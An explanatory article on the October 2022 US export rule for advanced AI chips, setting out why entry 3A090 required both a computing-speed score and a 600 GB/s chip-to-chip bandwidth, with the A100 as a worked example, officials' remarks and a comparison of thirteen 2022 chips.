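# Why the October 2022 US AI chip rule tested both computing speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth

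## What the October 2022 rule controlled and how its two thresholds worked

On 7 October 2022 the United States announced a rule that restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips then in use for artificial intelligence (AI). The new chip control required a licence to send a chip to China only if the chip met two thresholds. It had to calculate above a set speed and be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

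The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It explained at length why Chinese access to advanced computing was a concern, but said very little about why the rule should cover fast chips only if they also had fast links to other chips. Because the rule required both, a manufacturer could keep a chip's full computing speed, slow down its links and go on selling it in China.

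### Licences, classifications and dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, whose entries describe goods by their technical characteristics. Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number. To find out whether a product needs a licence, an exporter first looks for its code, according to BIS's *Classify your item* guidance. The list has ten broad categories, each with five product groups, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List* page. In October 2022, BIS created the code 3A090 for advanced computing chips. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods such as equipment and components, and the remaining digits for the particular entry.

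An exporter needs a licence to send a listed product to certain destinations, but the product is not banned. For 3A090, the main destination was China. The requirement also covered Hong Kong, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to Macau from 17 January 2023, according to its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023).

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) applied a "presumption of denial" to most licence applications, meaning officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave them grounds to approve it. Kendler (2022), who ran export administration at BIS, told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that reviewers would consider the non-commercial uses of the goods and the risk that they would end up with the military. Kendler added that facilities in China belonging to companies from the United States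 and allied countries would get case-by-case review instead. BIS expected the new requirements for advanced computing items to bring in about 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

Many advanced chips are made outside the United States, so a control on US exports alone would have missed them. BIS therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which extended the controls to foreign-made chips bound for China if they were produced using certain American software, technology or factory equipment.

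The rule's controls on some chipmaking equipment began on 7 October 2022, the day of the announcement, and its controls on chips and supercomputers began on 21 October. The joint test in 3A090 lasted a little under thirteen months, until a replacement rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023 with new thresholds that left out link speed.

### Chips, clusters and AI training

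A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries microscopic electronic switches called transistors. The most important chip here is the A100, from the American company Nvidia. It has 54.2 billion transistors and is made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC (NVIDIA, 2020). The A100 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, which takes many simple calculations done at the same time. The same design suits AI, where most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers.

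The AI models at issue are huge sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for good values for these weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

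Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, and the model may not fit in one chip's memory. Developers therefore connect many chips into a cluster and divide the computation among them. The chips have to send one another partial results during training. While a chip waits for data it needs for the next step, it can't make full use of its computing speed.

Inside a server (a single computer in a data centre), A100s exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between its own chips. In a data sheet for servers with 4, 8 or 16 A100s, NVIDIA (2020) described the whole machine as working like "a single gigantic GPU". Data travels between servers over network cables, which are much slower. An A100's NVLink connections together carry 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, while one of the network types Nvidia mentioned for the A100 runs at 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes,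 per second (a byte is eight bits).

### The wording of 3A090.a

The paragraph of the entry that did the work is 3A090.a. It opens with the interconnect threshold: an aggregate transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, over all inputs and outputs, to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories. The next words are "and any of the following". Four ways of meeting the compute threshold come after them, all with the figure 4800, which is a number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

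1. The chip's ordinary digital processors, which carry out machine instructions, reach 4800 in total.
2. Other digital calculating circuits on the chip, which the first calculation leaves out, reach 4800 in total.
3. Analog circuits, or circuits that use more than two signal levels, reach 4800 in total. Such circuits have no obvious bit length, and BIS assigned them a fixed multiplier of 8.
4. Any combination of these adds up to 4800.

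None of the amounts can be negative, so a chip that satisfies one of the first three conditions satisfies the fourth as well. The entry therefore comes down to two numbers. With *B* for the transfer rate in gigabytes per second and *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ for the scores of the three kinds of circuit, 3A090.a applied when

*B* ≥ 600 **and** *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃ ≥ 4800.

The fourth condition added together the computing power of different kinds of circuit, so a designer could not avoid the rule by dividing it among them. A chip that scored 3000 from ordinary processors and 2000 from analog units would have a total score of 5000.

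Entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both the compute threshold and the bandwidth threshold. Some summaries wrongly present the two as alternatives, an easy mistake because the entry does offer alternatives on the compute side. Kendler said in the briefing that the restrictions covered chips that exceeded 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and "are also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". A chip with a compute score of 10,000 and links of 500 gigabytes per second was outside 3A090, as was one with a compute score of 4,000 and links of 900 gigabytes per second.

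The test did not depend on the type of chip or on what the buyer planned to do with it. BIS's examples included GPUs, neural processors, programmable logic chips and circuits designed for a single application. When an exporter asked how BIS defined artificial intelligence for the rule, Kendler replied that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

### How to count the computing speed

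The rule states its compute threshold in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. An operation is a single elementary step, such as one addition or one multiplication, so each step in a calculation on a grid of numbers counts separately. For operations on floating-point numbers, which computers use for most quantities with a fractional part, engineers usually write TFLOPS instead.

A raw count of operations would favour chips that work with short numbers. A computer stores each number as a string of bits, and a longer string gives more precision but takes more circuitry to process. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits. AI training can mostly use 16, and inference can often manage with 8 or fewer. A chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones with similar hardware. BIS dealt with this by multiplying the rate by the bit length:

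compute score = bit length × TOPS.

BIS gave two examples in a technical note. A chip reaches the 4800 threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Most chips can work in several formats and so have several scores, of which the rule counted the highest. The rate had to be the theoretical maximum, with every processing element busy at once, and BIS took this to be the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Real programs rarely reach that figure, but an exporter, a customs officer or a competitor can look it up without running the chip or arguing over which program makes a fair test.

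BIS used the largest advertised number, except that it counted only figures for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Chipmakers often also advertise a higher speed for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Many of the weights in a trained model matter so little that engineers can set them to zero, and the A100's advertised speed doubles when two of every four numbers are zero. If BIS had counted the sparse figure, a chip with half the A100's dense speed could have reached the threshold.

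The notes were less clear on other points. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the bit length of an operation as the length of its longest input or output. The A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers and can add up the results at 32 bits, which NVIDIA calls mixed precision. On a literal reading, that might be a 32-bit operation, which would double the score. BIS's example of 300 trillion floating-point operations at 16 bits suggests the lower reading. The A100 met the threshold on either reading, but a chip half as fast would have met it only on the 32-bit one. One commenter complained to BIS that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry. Another asked whether the definition, which covered even simple bit manipulation, was meant to include parts for network routers and switches. BIS replied in 2023 that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment, and agreed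 that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous.

### How to count the link speed

The interconnect threshold applies to the combined bandwidth of all a chip's qualifying connections, counting traffic in both directions. A chip with ten links that each carry 30 gigabytes per second out and 30 in would total 600 gigabytes per second. Network engineers commonly state the speed in one direction only, which gives half that number, so figures from different sources may not be directly comparable.

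The threshold applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated transfer rate. On its face, this phrase covers a chip shipped with some of its links switched off in software, if the owner could switch them back on. A manufacturer could therefore get below 600 only by making a change that the buyer could not reverse by reprogramming.

The most important words for understanding the threshold are "other than volatile memories". Volatile memory is a computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A GPU has a large amount of it right next to the processor and constantly reads from it and writes to it. The rate of that exchange, called memory bandwidth, affects how fast one chip can work on its own, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about how well the chip would work in a group.

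Without the exclusion, the threshold would have measured mostly memory traffic rather than traffic between chips. NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100 (2021) lists memory bandwidth of 1,555 to 2,039 gigabytes per second, depending on the version, so memory traffic alone would have put the chip far above 600. The A100's predecessor, the V100, exchanged roughly 900 gigabytes per second with its memory and only 300 with other GPUs. That was half the interconnect threshold as BIS wrote it, but the V100 would have easily met the threshold if memory had counted. With memory excluded, the threshold mainly measures a chip's traffic with other processors and the rest of the computer.

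### The A100 as a worked example

The A100 was a leading AI chip when BIS wrote the rule. In dense arithmetic it performs 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, so its compute score is 16 × 312 = 4992, which is 4 per cent above the threshold. The other formats in NVIDIA's article give the following scores:

| Number format | Peak dense rate (trillions per second) | Bit length | Compute score |
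|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 64 | 1248 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4992 |
| 4-bit integer | 1248 | 4 | 4992 |
| 1-bit (binary) | 4992 | 1 | 4992 |

At 16 bits and below, the A100's speed rises in proportion as the bit length falls, so the product of the two stays the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore gives the A100 a single score for AI work, whichever of these formats a programmer picks. In the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations need, the A100 reaches only about a quarter of the threshold. A chip would have to perform 75 trillion 64-bit operations per second to qualify on that basis alone. The A100 came under 3A090 because of its speed at low precision, the kind of arithmetic that AI uses.

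The A100 has twelve NVLink connections, each carrying 25 gigabytes per second in each direction. Together they carry 12 × 25 × 2 = 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the figure in the rule. The chip also has a general-purpose connection to the rest of the computer, called PCIe, which NVIDIA rates at 64 gigabytes per second. A strict sum over all inputs and outputs would seem to include PCIe, for a total of 664. With either total, the A100 met the interconnect threshold as well as the one for computing speed.

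The thresholds' resemblance to the A100 is probably deliberate. Six weeks before the rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 to China. The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips with both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed "roughly equivalent to the A100", according to a company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022).

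The A100 also came in more than one physical form. One version puts the chip on a server board, where up to sixteen A100s can communicate over NVLink at full speed. Another puts it on a plug-in card, and a bridge can join two of these cards at 600 gigabytes per second. A buyer could use the card alone, with only its PCIe connection, but that would not have exempted the chip from the rule, because the test applied to what the integrated circuit could do, regardless of how it was installed.

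### Computers, lesser chips and supercomputers

A companion entry, 4A090, extended the control to computers, electronic assemblies and components that contained at least one 3A090 chip. A commenter objected that this was too broad for a civilian product that happened to include a single controlled chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, saying that exporters could otherwise get around the chip control by building the chips into larger products.

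BIS also created a lower tier, in paragraph 3A991.p, for chips that 3A090 did not catch. It used the same two kinds of measurement with much lower thresholds, and a chip had to meet only one of them. The thresholds were 8 TOPS and a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second to or from chips other than volatile memories. The TOPS figure was not multiplied by bit length, so a chip qualified if it could do 8 trillion operations per second of any length. The A100 can do 78 times that many at 8 bits.

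The lower tier was also less restrictive. BIS controlled these chips for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporting them to Iran, Syria or North Korea required a licence. A chip with the A100's computing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second would have fallen into 3A991.p. Its seller would not have needed a licence for an ordinary sale to China, but could still have needed one because of who the buyer was or what the buyer planned to build.

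A separate control covered supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence for specified goods, including some that could otherwise go to China without one, if they knew that the goods would go into a supercomputer there or help someone to develop, run or repair one. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. The definition set no minimum speed for the links inside the machine.

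A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. At the A100's peak 64-bit rate, it would take about 5,100 A100s to reach 100 petaflops. Kendler described machines above this threshold as "exascale supercomputers", although exascale usually means 1,000 petaflops, ten times as much. Berkeley Lab's guidance for its own staff incorrectly gave the 64-bit threshold as 1090 petaflops.

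### What the rule left unexplained

BIS wrote several pages about the dangers it saw in China's use of advanced computing, including weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance. It gave these as reasons for restricting powerful chips and supercomputers, but it did not explain there why a chip's computing speed counted only if the chip also had fast links, or why it set the bandwidth threshold at 600 gigabytes per second. It also did not explain these choices in the questions and answers it had published by January 2023.

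The omission is more puzzling because BIS joined the same two measurements with "or" in the lower-tier control, 3A991.p, and could have done the same in 3A090. It used "and" instead, which made the stricter control narrower than "or" would have. BIS asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" would be better for these chips, but did not explain why it had chosen this one.

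## What US officials said about the reasons

A week before the rule, a White House official answering a question about Nvidia made the clearest public remark on why chip-to-chip bandwidth mattered. The officials who presented the rule either listed bandwidth as part of the test or did not mention it.

### Kendler's briefing

On 13 October 2022, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, Kendler publicly described it in detail. Kendler had direct knowledge of the rule and spoke from a written text, which BIS later posted.

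Kendler said AI capabilities are "facilitated by supercomputing, built on advanced semiconductors". On this view, China needs advanced chips to build supercomputers and needs supercomputers to develop advanced AI, which its armed forces could use to plan and make decisions faster and more accurately. Restricting the chips would therefore hold back these military uses.

Kendler also said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worried about chip sales to civilian buyers because they might also benefit China's military. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between its civilian technology sector and its armed forces. BIS added in 2023 that this policy had made it much harder to tell which sales would serve only civilian purposes. That difficulty helps to explain why BIS tested the chip's technical parameters rather than the buyer's plans.

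A supercomputer is a large number of processors working together, so concern about supercomputers is some reason to care how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Kendler did not draw that conclusion. When the two thresholds came up later in the briefing, Kendler said that a fast chip must "also" have fast links to come under the rule. This described the interconnect threshold as a further limit on the rule's reach but gave no reason for it.

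Kendler said BIS had "scoped" the measures narrowly because of the semiconductor industry's importance to the world economy, and hoped to affect ordinary commerce as little as possible. That statement covered the whole package, including the controls on chipmaking equipment, so it doesn't show that BIS added the interconnect threshold to protect sales. It does make that motive plausible, because the second threshold narrowed the chip control.

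The supercomputer control may also have made a narrow chip control easier to accept, because chips with slow links could still be restricted if they were bound for a Chinese supercomputer. Kendler described the two controls one after the other but did not say that one made up for gaps in the other. BIS received more than 100 questions for the briefing, and none of the ten in Kendler's closing question-and-answer section was about why a chip had to meet both thresholds.

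### Keeping "as large of a lead as possible"

Kendler traced the new approach to a speech that Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, gave on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for export controls, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips, which store data.

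BIS seems to have had a fixed limit in mind, rather than a sliding scale that officials raise as technology improves. A sliding scale gives buyers in the restricted country better chips every few years, while a fixed limit can let them fall further behind. At an event in October 2022, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, asked the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, whether the limit would move as chips advanced. Estevez answered that he expected to be "standing on that floor", according to CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

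BIS later described Sullivan's speech as a preview of the policy behind the rule. Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer outside government, called the rule "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

The speech helps to explain why the rule was so strict, but Sullivan did not mention connections between chips. If the administration had wanted only the largest possible lead, it would have had reason to restrict chips that met either threshold, not just those that met both. Some other consideration apparently led officials to choose the narrower test. They may have thought that chips with slow links were less dangerous, or they may have wanted to spare some commercial sales.

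### A White House official on interconnect speed

The closest thing to an official explanation came from Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Chhabra spoke on 30 September 2022 at an event at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. BIS had recently restricted exports of Nvidia's chips through an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that certain exports now need a licence. The moderator asked whether the restriction was a one-off or a sign of more to come.

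Chhabra replied that a public rule usually followed such letters and set out the rationale. He then said that the restrictions covered the most advanced AI chips on the market, which combined computing power with interconnect speed, "meaning when they are combined with a large number of other chips" (transcript, Brookings' *Global China*, 2022). He said the government was concerned about how some countries might use these chips for modelling, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and weapons development.

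Chhabra's spoken answer is loosely worded, but it fairly clearly means that officials looked at interconnect speed because they were thinking about chips in large groups. He was in a good position to know, because he was personally consulting allies about technology restrictions, and BIS officials later said that information from the National Security Council had informed their work on the rule. His remark was about the letters, but the August letter to Nvidia had already combined the same two kinds of measurement as the rule.

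From his remark, a reader can build a full argument for the joint test:

1. The danger comes from very large computations, which need many chips.
2. Chips that work together in large numbers need fast links.
3. A fast chip with slow links is therefore much less dangerous, and companies can go on selling it to China.

Chhabra's words support the first two steps. The third step, which justifies controlling only chips that met both thresholds, is an inference. Chhabra did not state it, and neither did Kendler, Sullivan or Estevez in their public remarks in September and October 2022. None of the four called link speed a proxy for a chip's usefulness in a cluster.

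In 2023, a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the type of interconnect mattered to the definition of a supercomputer. BIS answered that supercomputers typically have thousands of processor cores working in parallel in one place, connected by a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. This answer supports the second step only loosely, because InfiniBand and Ethernet commonly run between servers, while the 600 figure matches NVLink, which worked mainly inside a server. The supercomputer definition also sets no minimum link speed.

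A simpler reading is that officials picked out the leading AI chip and then wrote down two of its specifications. Chhabra spoke of the most advanced chips on the market, and Kendler said BIS had designed the measures to cover only the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today". This reading explains the number 600 well, but not why BIS chose link speed from among all the A100's specifications. Chhabra's remark explains that choice, so both readings could be right.

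### Security and trade

A senior administration official briefed reporters the day before the announcement. The official's remark in The New York Times' *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* was about which licences the government would grant and did not explain how it had chosen the thresholds.

Estevez spoke more openly about the thinking behind the rule. As head of BIS he knew its aims directly, but he had come from a long career in defence and told the audience at CNAS that he was not an export control lawyer, so his evidence is probably better on the aims than on the technical details. In July 2022 he told both houses of Congress that he was reviewing policy towards China. He repeated part of that testimony in the press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor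 Manufacturing Items* (2022), saying that his "north star" was to protect national security and keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services.

At CNAS on 27 October, Estevez said the rule restricted the "highest end chips" for AI and supercomputers, and that BIS had aimed it at a subset of the semiconductor business. He did not mention chip-to-chip bandwidth. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, asked whether BIS had weighed the foreseeable damage to China's economy. Estevez said this could be a consideration but national security would trump it. He had already told the audience that "we do not balance trade with national security", and later added that nobody had ever asked him to.

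This is in tension with Kendler's statement that BIS kept the measures narrow for the sake of commerce. If BIS added the interconnect threshold to protect American sales, it was balancing trade against security after all. The two statements are compatible if officials thought that fast chips with slow links posed little threat, because BIS could then leave those chips unrestricted without reducing security. The real reason for the threshold would then be the third step of the argument above. But Estevez and Kendler were both talking about the rule as a whole, and neither applied these statements to particular chips.

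Estevez also said that companies wanted clarity and fairness, with the same standard for every chipmaker. A month earlier, while discussing limits on American investment in China, Chhabra had said that companies often expressed a preference for clear "red lines" over a long review. That preference is a reason to use published technical thresholds, but it doesn't explain why the rule used two.

Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) reports that in January 2026, after leaving office, Estevez said the national security establishment was concerned about "the outcome of those chips", meaning AI that would be useful to the military. He gave a longer account in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, an interview about three and a half years after the controls began, saying the aim had been to slow the development of AI for military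 applications in China.

In the same interview, Estevez described a checklist that officials used for major controls. They asked what they were trying to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it and whether they could enforce it. They also considered the effect on industry, the need for allies and the likely retaliation. He said officials had considered the argument that lost sales in China would leave American companies with less money for research, but he rejected it. This suggests that officials discussed commercial effects more than his 2022 remarks implied.

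He also said that Chinese developers now have to link worse chips together, which is much more complex and takes more power and money. So by 2026 he was describing the effect of the controls partly by how well chips work together. However, he was talking about chips that China can make itself, and he did not say that this was why BIS tested chip-to-chip bandwidth in 2022. By then he was also defending the controls against the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, so hindsight may have influenced his account.

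### How BIS developed the rule

BIS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they began developing the rule in spring 2022, according to GAO's December 2024 report, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. They drew on information the National Security Council had provided that January and on public comments from 2018 about emerging and foundational technologies.

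The officials told GAO that they had asked other departments for technical help, including Energy Department staff with expertise in advanced semiconductors. To set technical specifications, they talked to experts in federal agencies and companies. They also consulted the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, whose members come from industry and government, about how to minimise market disruption. GAO described the 2022 rule together with two rules from 2023, so some of these steps may have been taken only for the later rules.

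If the committee did advise on the 2022 thresholds, people with commercial concerns contributed to the technical work, whatever instructions Estevez received from his superiors, and the joint test may have had more than one reason. A government specialist could have supported the interconnect threshold because it picked out chips suited to large clusters, while a company representative could have supported it because it left other fast chips on the market. Neither GAO nor Kendler explained how BIS arrived at 600 gigabytes per second.

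Many companies found the consultation too limited. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, complained in *SIA Comments on Interim Final Rule* (2023) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set up no formal process for industry to review the rule before publication. The association supposed that BIS had "likely sought some limited input" from its advisory committees. BIS replied in October 2023 that it had consulted the committees, but that the security concerns had required it to put controls in place quickly. It added that it had worked with them "extensively" since publication to revise the thresholds in 3A090. The contrast suggests that the committees had less influence on the original thresholds.

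BIS feared that Chinese buyers would stockpile controlled goods if it gave them notice, which was a reason to publish the rule before taking public comments. Haste is a weaker explanation for the thresholds, because officials had been working on the rule for about six months. Estevez said at CNAS that BIS had spent a while on it and had issued it once it was ready. Officials therefore had enough time to settle on a reason for requiring both thresholds, even if BIS chose not to publish one.

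BIS may have given the advisory committees an explanation of the 600 figure that it has not given the public. When a commenter asked it to let the committees see the policy justifications for its controls on electronics and computers, BIS answered that it tries to share the background and goals of its controls with them, particularly in closed sessions.

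## Which chips of 2022 the joint test caught and which it spared

Chipmakers advertise the speed and bandwidth figures that the rule relied on, so anyone can check the effects of the two thresholds. The most informative cases are the few chips of 2022 that were fast enough to be controlled but stayed outside 3A090 only because their chip-to-chip bandwidth was too low. They included a gaming chip, a Chinese chip for running trained AI models, and a British chip made to work in large groups to train AI.

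### The August letters

According to the company filing that Shacknews reproduced, the letter Nvidia received on 26 August 2022 covered exports of the A100 and its coming successor, the H100, to China, Hong Kong and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately and also applied to the A100X, a related Nvidia product, and any system containing one of these chips, such as Nvidia's DGX servers.

The government could name the chips Nvidia had already announced, but it had to cover later ones with thresholds for both peak speed and chip-to-chip speed, set at roughly the A100's level. Officials therefore did not add the chip-to-chip condition to the October rule at the last minute. The filing doesn't give numbers for the thresholds, so it doesn't show whether officials had already settled on 4800 and 600.

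The government also told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk that the products would go to a "military end use" or "military end user" in China or Russia, according to the filing quoted in Security Systems News' *Sale of top AI chips to be halted with China*. That risk is a reason to restrict the A100, but it does not explain why a future chip should need a licence only if its links were also fast. Nvidia's $5.9 billion revenue forecast for the quarter included about $400 million of possible sales to China, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported, so the letter put roughly 7 per cent of the forecast at risk.

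AMD, Nvidia's smaller American rival, said it had also received notice, but less is known about its letter. A questioner at the October briefing listed AMD's MI250 and MI250X among the affected chips, citing the companies' public statements, but Kendler declined to say whether BIS had sent specific letters. AMD told reporters at the time that it did not expect the requirement to affect its older MI100 chip. In its report for the quarter that ended in September, AMD warned investors that difficulty getting licences, or predicting when they would come, made shipments harder to forecast.

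The MI250X exceeded the A100 in both computing speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth, and the MI100 fell below it in both. AMD's account is therefore as consistent with a test of computing speed alone as with a joint test. The direct evidence that chip-to-chip bandwidth mattered in August comes from Nvidia's filing.

### Thirteen chips and the two thresholds

The table below applies the October thresholds to thirteen chips released or announced by the time of the rule. The speed and bandwidth figures follow BIS's counting method, and bandwidth includes PCIe where it is separate from the chip's other links.

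| Chip | Peak rate (trillions of operations per second) | Compute score | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 664 | Both |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 1,028 | Both |
| AMD MI250X | 383 at 16 bits | 6,128 | 800 | Both |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 432 at 16 bits | 6,912 | 664 | Both |
| Biren BR100 | 1,024 at 16 bits | 16,384 | 640 | Both |
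| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 64 | Compute only |
| Alibaba Hanguang 800 | 825 at 8 bits | 6,600 | 64 | Compute only |
| Graphcore Bow | 350 at 16 bits | 5,600 | 384 | Compute only |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 at 16 bits | 4,400 | about 600 | Interconnect only |
| Nvidia V100 | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | 332 | Neither |
| Nvidia A40 | 149.7 at 16 bits | 2,395 | 177 | Neither |
| AMD MI100 | 184.6 at 16 bits | 2,954 | 340 | Neither |
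| Huawei Ascend 910 | 256 at 16 bits | 4,096 | about 300 | Neither |

All five chips that met both thresholds were designed for data centres, and their makers expected customers to connect them in groups. Four came from American companies. The fifth, the BR100, came from Biren, a Shanghai start-up that announced it in August 2022 and relied on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture it. The foreign direct product rule made this reliance on TSMC a problem for Biren, even though the chip was a Chinese design.

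Some of these results depend on how one counts. Google lists the TPU v4 with six links of 50 gigabytes per second. The total is 600 if that is the speed in one direction, as seems likely, and 300 if it covers both directions. Either way, the chip is outside 3A090 because its compute score is 8 per cent too low. Huawei has advertised the Ascend 910 at both 256 and 320 trillion operations per second, and the higher figure would give it a score of 5,120 and move it into the compute-only group. The MI250X has two processors in one package, each of which would score about 3,060 alone, but US export rules treat such a package as a single integrated circuit.

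The BR100 met the interconnect threshold only if PCIe counted. Its direct links to other chips carried 512 gigabytes per second and its PCIe connection another 128. Biren's website listed the total as 640 before the rule and 576 afterwards, which suggests the company counted PCIe and then cut the total to get below the threshold.

Intel seems to have counted the same way. The original Gaudi 2 had 24 network ports, each carrying 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction, for a total of 600. Intel later offered a version for China with 21 ports. Those ports carry 525 gigabytes per second, and PCIe brings the total to 589. A 22nd port would have raised it to 614. If PCIe had not counted, Intel could have kept 23 ports and stayed below 600.

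BIS could have set the interconnect threshold at 400 or 500 and caught the same five chips, because among the eight chips in the table that met the compute threshold, bandwidth jumps from 384 for the Bow to 640 for the BR100. The best explanation for 600 is still that it matches the A100's NVLink total. A lower threshold would have mattered for redesigned chips such as the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China.

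### The RTX 4090

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, is the clearest example of what the interconnect threshold did, because it was a mass-market product with a higher compute score than the A100. Nvidia announced the card on 20 September 2022 and began selling it on 12 October, five days after BIS announced the rule.

Nvidia advertised the card at 1,321 trillion operations per second for AI. That figure is for 8-bit sparse arithmetic, and the dense rate that BIS counted is half as high, at 660.6 trillion. The score is

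8 × 660.6 ≈ 5,285,

which is 10 per cent above the threshold and 6 per cent above the A100's 4,992.

The score overstates how good the RTX 4090 is for training. When a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers, it has to add up many results, and it can keep the running total in 16 bits or 32. Developers usually prefer 32 for training because rounding errors build up less. The RTX 4090 performs 330 trillion operations per second with 16-bit totals but only 165 trillion with 32-bit totals, while the A100 performs 312 trillion with either. The A100 is therefore nearly twice as fast with 32-bit totals, even though the RTX 4090 has a higher compute score.

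The RTX 4090 falls far short of the interconnect threshold. Nvidia had put NVLink on the previous top gaming card but left it off this one, so the chip communicates with the rest of the computer through PCIe. That carries about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction:

32 × 2 = 64,

or about 11 per cent of the threshold. The sockets for monitors would add less than 20 gigabytes per second if they counted. The RTX 4090 also had no dormant NVLink connections for a buyer to switch on.

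Nvidia's best gaming card exchanges about 1,008 gigabytes per second with its own memory. It would have met both thresholds if BIS had counted that traffic, but it fell outside 3A090 because the rule counted only transfers to or from chips "other than volatile memories."

It is less clear that officials had this card in mind. When Nvidia received its letter in August, the fastest gaming card on sale was the RTX 3090 Ti, with a compute score of about 2,560, so a threshold on computing speed alone would have spared every gaming card then available. If officials added the link condition to protect gaming sales, they either knew about the RTX 4090 before the public did or expected gaming chips to reach the threshold soon.

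They could easily have expected it. In 2020, Nvidia's top gaming card had a score of about 2,270, less than half the RTX 4090's. Nvidia's data-centre chips were also improving quickly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that their speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic had doubled about every 1.43 years.

### Gregory Allen's reading

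Within days of the rule, Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, offered an explanation of the interconnect condition in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. He wrote that the White House was using it to limit the controls to chips "designed to be networked together" in the data centres and supercomputing facilities that train and run large AI models. China would still be able to buy powerful chips meant for individual computers, such as those in video game consoles.

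The five chips that met both thresholds fit this reading well, and so does the RTX 4090, which went on sale that same week and would have been a better example for Allen than the consoles. The consoles would have been outside 3A090 even without a condition on links. The AMD graphics processors in Sony's PlayStation 5 and Microsoft's Xbox Series X perform about 10 and 12 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives them compute scores of about 330 and 390, less than a tenth of the threshold.

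The joint test did not separate data-centre chips from other chips either. Alibaba designed the Hanguang 800 for its own data centres, where it runs finished models for tasks such as image search. The chip easily met the compute threshold but had only a PCIe connection. A data centre can use many such chips with little traffic between them, because each answers different requests. Allen mentioned facilities that "train and run" large models, but a chip could run models very well and still escape the rule. The joint test singled out chips that could work closely together, which matters more for training.

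Graphcore's Bow is harder to reconcile with Allen's reading. The British company built it for AI training and offered systems with up to 1,024 of them, so it was clearly designed to be networked. It met the compute threshold by a wider margin than the A100, but its links carried only 384 gigabytes per second, including PCIe. BIS may have thought this too slow to matter, or used the A100 as its model without looking closely at a much less common chip. Either way, the interconnect threshold caught only the best-connected of the chips Allen described.

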